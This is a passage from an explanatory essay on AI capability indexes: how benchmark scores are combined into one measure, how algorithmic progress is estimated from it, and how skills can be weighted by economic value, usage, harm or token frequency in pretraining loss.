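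These weights depend on how sharply each benchmark separates models near a given level. The formula doesn't include usefulness, so a chess puzzle test with a steep curve would count for more than a medical advice test with a shallow one. IRT specialists plot this dependence as an item information curve, which a commenter on *A benchmark is a sensor* describes as a graph of how precisely a question measures a trait at each level of the trait.

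The derivation also shows why splitting a benchmark doubles its weight. Suppose two benchmarks have equal steepness, and one implies a capability of 150 and the other 160. The combined estimate is 155. If the publisher of the second splits it into two halves of similar difficulty and the index includes both, 160 counts twice and the estimate rises to 156.7. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges the problem and suggests fitting the formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, so that splitting would make no difference. But a benchmark's weight would then grow with its number of questions, so MMLU, a knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, would far outweigh a benchmark with 50.

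In a full fit, the difficulties and slopes also change. Results from new models change the estimated curves of the benchmarks they were run on, which changes the scores of older models run on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI tells users that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results.

### From capability to algorithmic progress

A capability score doesn't contain a rate of algorithmic progress until someone relates it to training compute. The paper does this with a straight line:

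$$C=k\ln F+b,$$

where F is a model's training compute, k is the capability gained when ln F rises by 1, and b measures the quality of the method. Better algorithms raise b, and a model then needs less compute for the same C. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b/k}.$$

It is hard to separate k from b because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. The researchers therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out those trained on another model's output, b rose by 0.297 a year. That yearly rise has the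 same effect as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

They also calculated a rate of about 9 times a year for a different frontier, made up of the models with the highest b at each date. A small, efficient model can be on this frontier without being among the most capable.

| Source of k | k | Yearly rate, most capable models | Yearly rate, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
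| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 8 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6 | 9 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The first three rows use the same capability scores and the same frontier models, yet the rate for the most capable models ranges from 4 to 20. A rough reconstruction explains why. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the paper's central figures imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. The part of the 0.55 that compute doesn't explain is Δb, so

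$$e^{\Delta b/k}\approx\frac{e^{0.55/k}}{4.5}.$$

The numerator, the factor by which effective compute grows each year, is 16 for k = 0.20, 26 for k = 0.168 and 98 for k = 0.12. If extra compute adds little capability, the same yearly gain corresponds to a very large amount of compute, and nearly all of it counts as better methods in the formula. Because k is in the exponent, modest differences in k produce large differences in the rate.

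The researchers trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure less than the other two, but found no strong reason to exclude it. As far as they know, Meta didn't train the smaller models in that family on the output of larger ones, a practice that would have flattened the relationship between compute and capability. Including the uncertainty within each family, they give a range of 1 to 50 for the most capable models and 3 to 40 for the most efficient.

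The last row has the most data but a known bias. Compute grew as methods improved, so fitting one line through all models attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute and makes the estimated rate too low. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20 times a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40, but the two effects are hard to separate there too. All these estimates assume that better methods raise b without changing k. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the switch from the LSTM to the transformer changed the slope, so the assumption fails for at least one major improvement.

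### The index in 2026

Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in the index in June 2026. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It combines tests it runs with independent leaderboards and developer-reported results. The formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out leaderboards that use chess-style ratings.

The data determine the weights, but Epoch AI still chooses which benchmarks to include. The Rosetta Stone paper says that its selection is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the fits gave between 0.43 and 0.64. This is a mild test, because removing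 benchmarks at random leaves the balance between skills roughly unchanged.

During 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number instead of one best value. It publishes the average of the range as the ECI, along with a 90% interval. The new fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it assumes that scores near 0% or 100% vary less than scores in the middle. Under these assumptions, a benchmark's weight is roughly proportional to

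$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\,p_b(1-p_b)}{s_b^2},$$

where s<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's noise. The factor p(1 − p) is no longer squared, so a nearly saturated benchmark keeps more of its weight. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would still have more than 60% of the weight at a capability of 160, compared with 28% under least squares. Changing the assumed noise can thus change which skills count, with the basket and the scores held constant.

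Epoch AI also tightened the rules for including a model. The paper included any model with four scores, while the index now requires four scores between 10% and 90%. In June, Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity required results on two benchmarks in the field, and they now require two scores between 5% and 95%. Both changes exclude models whose results lie mostly on the flat parts of the curves.

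In its table from September 2026, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 the highest score, 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of it, so their order is uncertain. The intervals are wider for older models whose scores are far from those of the two models that fix the scale. Meta's smallest LLaMA model, for example, scores 96.0, with an interval from 85.6 to 103.4.

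### Does one dimension suffice?

The formula assumes that a single number describes each model. If a model is strong at coding and weak at vision, the formula treats that as chance. Benchmark scores support this assumption surprisingly well. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that benchmarks covering a long period correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost every task.

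In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for dimensions beyond general capability. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, and the 12 largest weights ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30. Similarly, a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

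The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI. Burnham called the component "Claudiness".

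The analysis needed a complete table of scores, so Burnham filled each gap with scores from the five most similar models, which may have made models look more alike than they are. Other studies have found different numbers of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes such differences partly to sets of tests that don't cover enough abilities.

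The Rosetta Stone paper found a similar pattern in the errors of its one-dimensional fit. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the fit overestimated the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimated that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for tasks that combine text and images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit still explained about 81% of the variation on average.

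Burnham describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. He considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. This matters for an index because in the contingent world a developer could change its priorities and make the skills diverge, which past scores would not predict.

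High correlations are also weak evidence that compute multipliers are equal. Suppose the compute needed for coding fell 16-fold every year and the compute needed for factual recall fell 2-fold. Each year's models would beat the previous year's at both, so benchmarks of the two skills would rank the models identically. One number per model would predict all the scores well, but no single multiplier would describe the progress in both skills.

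The assumption that ability has one dimension is much harder to defend when people take the tests too. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In the summer of 2026, researchers extended the index to four skills and added human scores, from average people to committees of experts. Their formula gives each benchmark four positive numbers, called loadings, that measure how much it depends on each skill.

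The researchers used the benchmarks that loaded most purely on each skill to name the four skills: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) and legacy question answering. Frontier models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, which the researchers attribute mainly to the tests rewarding broad recall. On fluid intelligence, the best models outscored average people but no other human group. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-dimensional version.

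The data alone didn't determine the four skills. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs found different sets of skills until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that a new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic capabilities.

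The formula adds the four skills together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another on any benchmark that depends on both. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, similar to the valuation that doesn't let one skill replace another, but the fit didn't converge. The scores are too sparse to show how skills substitute for one another. The method also gives each model four scores, so anyone who wants a single number has to choose weights for them.

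### Are the intervals meaningful?

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Epoch AI similarly says that, in theory, a rise in the ECI from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Statements that AI progress is steady or accelerating depend on this claim, including Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has risen faster since reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

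Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the intervals come from the formula, not the models. The logistic curve makes a step from 27% to 50% worth 1 unit and one from 27% to 88% worth 3. A different curve would give different steps, and different curves fit the scores almost equally well. When the Rosetta Stone paper replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the share of variation explained went from 86.4% to 86.8%.

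Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because the overall trend would look much the same with a different one. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data can only rank models. A steady rise in the ECI could then reflect slowing progress measured by increasingly discriminating benchmarks, or accelerating progress measured by less discriminating ones. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He grants that this doesn't prove that the index is distorted, since the formula may have adjusted for the change correctly.

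If all benchmarks had the same slope, the formula would yield a true interval scale, because one unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Psychometricians call this special case the Rasch model. But Lewis points out that the scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may not rise in proportion to the ability behind it.

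When the paper included models from before 2023, it estimated a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the second step feel smaller, or that sparse data had distorted the early estimates. Lewis thinks there may be nothing to explain, because the sizes of the two gaps come from the formula.

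Epoch AI doesn't claim that everything rises in proportion to the ECI. It noted at the launch that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate, a steady rise of 14 points a year on the ECI means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year. A commenter on Lewis's post wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him.

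The Rosetta Stone paper has a better defence for its main use. It says that the meaning of a capability score is unclear, but that many applications, such as estimating algorithmic progress, don't need an intuitive interpretation. This is right in principle, because a compute multiplier is a horizontal gap between curves, and stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change that gap as long as the levels stay in the same order.

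The paper's estimate, however, depends on the intervals. The paper measures k on the Llama models and applies it to more capable ones, which works only if a unit of capability is worth the same at both levels. If the scale exaggerated the gaps between recent models by 20%, the true yearly gain would be 0.46 units instead of 0.55, and the reconstruction above would give 3.4 times a year instead of 6. Scher's catch-up method avoids this problem because it compares only models that have passed the same level.

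## Weighting skills by economic value or actual use

A latent capability score gives the most weight to the benchmarks that separate models most sharply, whether or not anyone needs the skills they test. We could instead weight each skill by the money or time people spend on work that uses it. Charles Hulten made the economic case for doing so in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose an economy becomes slightly more efficient at one activity. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, showed how to calculate the effect on the whole economy, even when some industries supply others. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, states the result as

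$$\frac{d\,\text{TFP}}{\text{TFP}}\approx\sum_i\delta_i\,\frac{dA_i}{A_i},\qquad \delta_i=\frac{p_i y_i}{\sum_j p_j c_j}.$$

A<sub>i</sub> is the efficiency of activity i, and TFP (total factor productivity) is the economy's output per unit of labour and capital combined. The Domar weight δ<sub>i</sub> is the activity's sales divided by total spending on final goods. If firms spend an amount equal to 5% of that total on programming, a 10% gain in programming efficiency raises aggregate output by about 0.5%.

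People will rearrange their work after the gain, but for a small gain this makes almost no difference. In an efficient economy, the last dollar spent on each activity already brings the same benefit, so moving a few dollars between activities gains almost nothing. We therefore need only prices and quantities, not estimates of how users value each skill.

The weights can add up to more than 1. If a farmer sells $60 of wheat to a baker who turns it into $100 of bread, the weights are 0.6 for farming and 1 for baking. A 1% gain in both raises output by 1.6%, because the baker also benefits from cheaper wheat. Firms likewise buy much coding to produce something else, so its weight should come from all sales of coding, not only from what consumers spend on software.

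### Large gains and bottlenecks

The theorem is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small changes, and compute multipliers of 4 and 16 are large. For example, an office might spend 50% of its time on coding, 30% on mathematics and 20% on looking up facts, and AI might divide those times by 16, 4 and 1 respectively.

| Activity | Hours before | Time falls by a factor of | Hours after | Share of time after |
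|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 16 | 3.1 | 10.2% |
| Mathematics | 30 | 4 | 7.5 | 24.5% |
| Looking up facts | 20 | 1 | 20 | 65.3% |
| Total | 100 | | 30.6 | 100% |

The same work now takes 30.6 hours instead of 100, so it is about 3.3 times faster. This is the harmonic mean of the three factors, weighted by the old time shares. Applying Hulten's weights to the logarithms of the gains gives 16<sup>0.5</sup> × 4<sup>0.3</sup>, or 6.1, almost twice as high. This calculation keeps coding's weight at 50%, although coding's share of the time falls to about 10% as it gets faster. Even if coding and mathematics took no time, the work would be only 5 times faster, because looking up facts would still take 20 hours.

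For small gains, the two calculations nearly agree. If coding becomes 10% more efficient and nothing else changes, the office gets 4.8% more work done per hour by the exact calculation and 4.9% more by the approximation.

The error in Hulten's weights depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people do more of an activity when it becomes faster. At an elasticity of 0, they do the activities in fixed proportions, so the activities are complements. At 1, they spend the same share of their time on each activity as before, and Hulten's weights are exact. Above 1, they shift their time towards the activities that improved, and the weights understate the gain. If the elasticity σ is constant, the combined gain is the power mean with p = σ − 1, so the elasticity determines which average to use.

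| Elasticity of substitution | Average it implies | Combined gain for the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmonic mean | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | Power mean with p = −0.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 6.1 |
| 2 | Arithmetic mean | 9.4 |

Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) notes that jumps in the oil price came before almost all US recessions, and that the damage seemed far greater than the size of the oil sector would allow. Little can replace oil in the short run, so a shortage holds back everything that depends on it. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extended Hulten's theorem to large changes by adding terms for substitution, which almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

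Complements have the opposite effect on gains, because money and labour move towards the activities that have not improved, which then slow down the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift took 20 percentage points off US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014. An index of AI skills with fixed value weights would leave out the same effect.

The office example also assumed that a 16-fold compute multiplier makes coding 16 times faster, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in effective compute halves the time an activity takes. Coding then becomes 2.3 times faster and mathematics 1.5 times faster, and the office's work becomes only 1.6 times cheaper. To apply value weights to compute multipliers, we therefore need to know each skill's share of spending and how much time additional effective compute saves on it. Statistical agencies publish data on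 spending, but data on time savings are much harder to find.

### GDPval

Benchmarks of real work avoid part of this problem by testing whole tasks instead of skills. The best known is OpenAI's *GDPval*. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

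Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

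The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the graders preferred the AI's work or called a tie. Economic value determines which occupations are included but doesn't otherwise affect the score. Each occupation has five of the 220 public tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers, who earn far more in total. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a dollar value for every task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, but the headline score doesn't use these values.

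At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The standard GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). GPT-5.2 Pro therefore leads by 3 points if ties count in full and by 10 points if they don't count.

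Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with one another, so it has no human benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 rating points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of this test. On a standard Elo scale, the judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

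GDPval leaves out manual work, as well as office work that depends on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues. Each task comes with everything needed to complete it. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think even a perfect score would mean that professionals delegate more work to AI, not that it has replaced them.

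### The Remote Labor Index

For the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and, after several rounds of review, kept 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. They left out physical work, work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

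Each project's price is what the freelancer reported the work cost. The median is $200 and the mean is $633, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues also add up the prices of the projects that pass, which gives the dollars earned. The next table shows both measures for the AI agents tested at launch.

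| Agent | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of the $143,991 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Grok 4 ranked above GPT-5 by number of projects completed but below it by their dollar value. Grok 4 completed only five projects and GPT-5 four, so one expensive project could change the order. All six agents completed a smaller share of the total dollar value than of the projects, because they mostly succeeded at cheaper projects.

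Another measure, "autoflation", is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle when the cheapest acceptable producer, human or AI, does each project. Because the bundle is fixed, autoflation works like a Laspeyres price index. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page instead defines cost savings as the average of the percentage savings on each project. If one project is priced at $10,000 and another at $200, and an AI can do only the second, at almost no cost, autoflation is about 2% but the average saving is about 50%.

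Automation rates have risen quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cited Anthropic's comparisons, which put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. If Fable 5.2 did its 41.3% of projects for free, and those projects had average prices, the cost of the whole bundle would fall by a factor of 1.7.

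Some of the increase came from better testing conditions. The original tests gave agents up to an hour and $30 for each project. By mid-2026 the limits were 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each draft. But better conditions alone did little for older models. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it had more time and software than the first models tested.

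In the mid-2026 results, the success rate did not fall as projects took humans longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Weighting projects by hours would therefore have given a similar score to counting each project equally, although the 2025 models had scored much lower when projects were weighted by dollars than when they were not.

### Other tests of professional work

APEX-Agents, a 2026 suite from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It places each task among irrelevant files, as in a real office, and an AI judge checks the answers against a list of required facts. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. The three benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as coverage, so averaging their scores would not make the result more representative of the economy.

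*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch AI employees' own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards expected of human staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Such a suite is more useful than GDPval to the employer that builds it, but a hospital or a law firm would need to build its own.

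The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported results on AA-Briefcase, the Intelligence Index's test of long office projects. Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead, at 1,800 rating points to 1,785, when a judge compared their work directly.

### Counting what people use AI for

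Companies that sell access to AI models have a more direct source of weights, because they can see how customers use the models. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which is a set of usage statistics rather than a single number. An AI system matches each conversation in a sample of Claude conversations to a task in O\*NET, the database OpenAI used for GDPval. Anthropic publishes each task's share of conversations.

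In the first edition, computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of conversations, while 3.4% of US workers were in those occupations. Later in 2025 Anthropic also counted traffic through its programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Computer and mathematical tasks were 44% of that traffic, compared with 36% of conversations in the Claude app.

OpenRouter, which sells developers access to models from many companies, counts tokens instead. Its December 2025 study of 100 trillion tokens, published with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens early in the year to more than half by the end. By contrast, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that programming made up 4.2% of consumer ChatGPT messages, and that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

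These figures describe different customers, but even for the same customers, the weights would depend on the unit counted. A conversation counts once whether it is a single question or a day's work. Counting tokens gives more weight to coding agents, which reread long files at every step. Spending depends on prices, and providers charge much less for text that a model has recently read. Wages measure what people would pay for the work without AI. The next table illustrates this with invented data for 1,000 conversations on one service. The wages column covers everyone who does these three kinds of work, with or without AI.

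| | Conversations | Tokens per conversation | Price per million tokens | Share of conversations | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 200,000 | $1 | 10% | 85% | 36% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 300 | 10,000 | $10 | 30% | 13% | 54% | 5% |
| Factual recall | 600 | 1,000 | $10 | 60% | 3% | 11% | 80% |
| Combined multiplier | | | | 2.0 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 |

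The skills rank in a different order under each of the four units. The last row is the weighted geometric mean of the multipliers 16, 4 and 1. With the same models, formula and customers, a provider that weighted skills by tokens would report a gain almost eight times as large as one that weighted them by wages.

### Whose priorities the weights encode

Anyone who chooses a set of weights also chooses whose needs the index will reflect, and which work it will ignore.

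| Measure | How it sets the weights | Whose priorities it reflects | Examples of work with little or no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Selects occupations by total pay, then weights them equally | Large employers', and OpenAI's | Manual work, conversations with colleagues |
| RLI, automation rate | Counts each project once | Upwork's customers', and the evaluators' | Tutoring, teamwork, projects with slow results |
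| RLI, dollars earned | Counts each project by its price | Upwork's customers with large budgets | The same, and cheap projects |
| APEX-Agents | Uses three professions | Mercor's, and the professionals' who wrote the tasks | All other occupations |
| Epoch AI's suite | Uses one organisation's tasks | One employer's | Work that Epoch AI doesn't do |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Counts conversations | Claude's users' | Work that people do without Claude |
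| OpenRouter study | Counts tokens | Developers who buy through one service | Short questions |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Gives four groups of benchmarks 25% each | Artificial Analysis's | Skills outside the four groups |

No single company or evaluator sets wage bills, so they may look like the most neutral weights, but they favor work that employers pay well for. Pay depends on scarcity, bargaining power and customers' wealth as well as on how much people need the work. An hour of corporate law therefore counts for several hours of elderly care. Weighting by hours worked would count an hour of each equally, and would suit someone who cares more about workers' time than employers' costs.

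When an index's weights are based on judgement, nobody can check whether coding, for example, deserves exactly 25%, but readers can see the number and recalculate the index with a different one. Outsiders can't easily do this when the weights come from usage data that only the provider can see.

### Are usage weights circular?

Weighting skills by actual use favors the tasks AI already does well, because people use it for those tasks. If a developer makes a model much better at coding, programmers use it more, so coding gets more weight and the index gives more credit to the improvement. Tasks that AI does badly get little weight, so the index can rise quickly while most work remains as slow as before.

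The office example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the staff use AI only for coding, because it doesn't yet help with anything else. An index weighted by usage then shows a 16-fold gain, but the office's work overall is only 1.9 times faster, because the half that isn't coding takes as long as before.

The weights are wrong because they leave out everything that people do without AI. A spending share is a valid weight in Hulten's theorem only if the total covers all spending, not just spending on AI. Weights that respond to improvements aren't a problem in themselves. The weights in real GDP do too, which is why statisticians update them.

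Usage weights would also be low for a new skill until businesses reorganised to use it. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and usage lagging indicators, because electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after their invention.

Supporters of usage weights can reasonably reply that usage is evidence of what people want from AI, while test designers can only guess. Spending is particularly good evidence because customers pay for each use, and the usage-weighted price index for AI services relies on this. Usage weights are also right for some questions. A company that wants to know how much a new model will help its existing customers should weight skills by what those customers do, and has no reason to include work they never bring to it.

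An index meant to answer questions about the whole economy needs weights from the whole economy. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) does this for physical and digital work by weighting each task by its share of US working time. Robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, and these tasks make up 34% of working hours. About 80% of task time is exposed to either robots or language models. If the cost of the remaining 20% stayed the same, today's bundle of work would become at most 5 times cheaper, even if the exposed work cost nothing.

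The same study also shows that measured progress depends heavily on how progress is defined. Robots can do tasks that take up a third of working hours, but they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. Weighting by wages instead of hours would also give less weight to the tasks robots can do, because the workers most exposed to robots earn less than others.

Whole-economy weights still cover only paid work. Cooking, cleaning and looking after children at home are unpaid, so they get no weight in GDP, GDPval or the RLI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that counting household production would have raised GDP by about a quarter in 2010. An analyst could include this work by combining time-use surveys with the wages of cooks, cleaners and childminders. Usage data capture some of it, since people ask chatbots for recipes and homework help, but only the tasks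 that a chatbot can already help with.

Weights from today's economy also can't include work that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours than other projects. As this continues, the RLI's projects, collected in 2025, will represent the freelance market less and less well.

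### Weighting by potential harm

A regulator may care more about the damage a skill could do than about its economic value, and the two can move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. But when OpenAI tested how well the two models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, without the safeguards it uses in its products, Astra scored 100% to Sol's 78.5% on one benchmark and 42.4% to Sol's 30.3% on another. An index weighted by office work would show a decline from Sol to Astra, while one weighted by cyber risk would show a large advance. Harm weights are difficult to estimate because the worst outcomes are rare and have no market price. The right average also depends on how an attack works. The smallest multiplier matters most when an attacker needs several skills at once, because the weakest skill limits the danger,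 but the largest matters most when any one of the skills would be enough.

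## Pretraining loss as an index weighted by token frequency

To weight skills by economic value, usage or harm, an analyst first has to estimate those quantities. Pretraining loss avoids that work. It measures how well a model predicts text, and text contains arithmetic, programs, legal arguments and recipes, so one number covers many skills. Nobody has to choose the weights, because each kind of text is weighted by its share of the test corpus.

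### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Averaging over all N tokens of a test corpus gives the cross-entropy loss:

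$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t.$$

Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

### Token shares as weights

Now sort the tokens by kind of text. If N<sub>k</sub> of them belong to kind k, and L<sub>k</sub> is the average loss on those tokens, then

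$$L=\sum_k w_k L_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{N_k}{N}.$$

Pretraining loss is an arithmetic mean of the losses on each kind of text, weighted by each kind's share of the tokens. If a corpus is 90% prose, 9.9% code and 0.1% mathematical proofs by token count, the loss on proofs has a weight of 0.001.

| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Loss | Contribution to the total | Fall in the total if this loss halves |
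|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 90% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Code | 9.9% | 1.0 | 0.099 | 2.6% |
| Proofs | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.04% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.9005 | |

Halving the loss on proofs would be a major advance, cutting the perplexity on them from 4.5 to 2.1, but it would lower the total loss by only 0.04%. Reducing the loss on prose from 2.0 to 1.9992, a change users would not notice, would lower the total by the same amount.

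In economic terms, the corpus is a fixed basket. The ratio of the new total loss to the old is a Laspeyres index of the losses on each kind of text, weighted by each kind's share of the old total loss (94.7% for prose, 5.2% for code and 0.08% for proofs). The overall perplexity is the geometric mean of the perplexities on each kind of text, weighted by token share.

Pretraining loss gives proofs a tiny weight because few people write them, regardless of how much depends on them. Within a single document, every token also counts equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose a test corpus of a million tokens includes 100 mathematics problems, each with one token that gives the answer. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 90% on all of them, it goes from failing most of the problems to solving most of them, but the average loss over the corpus falls by only about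 0.0002 nats.

The choice of corpus can affect the index more than the choice of model. If a new training method cuts the loss by 1% on prose, 20% on code and 50% on proofs, the overall reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on how much of each the corpus contains.

| Test corpus | Loss with the old method | Loss with the new method | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
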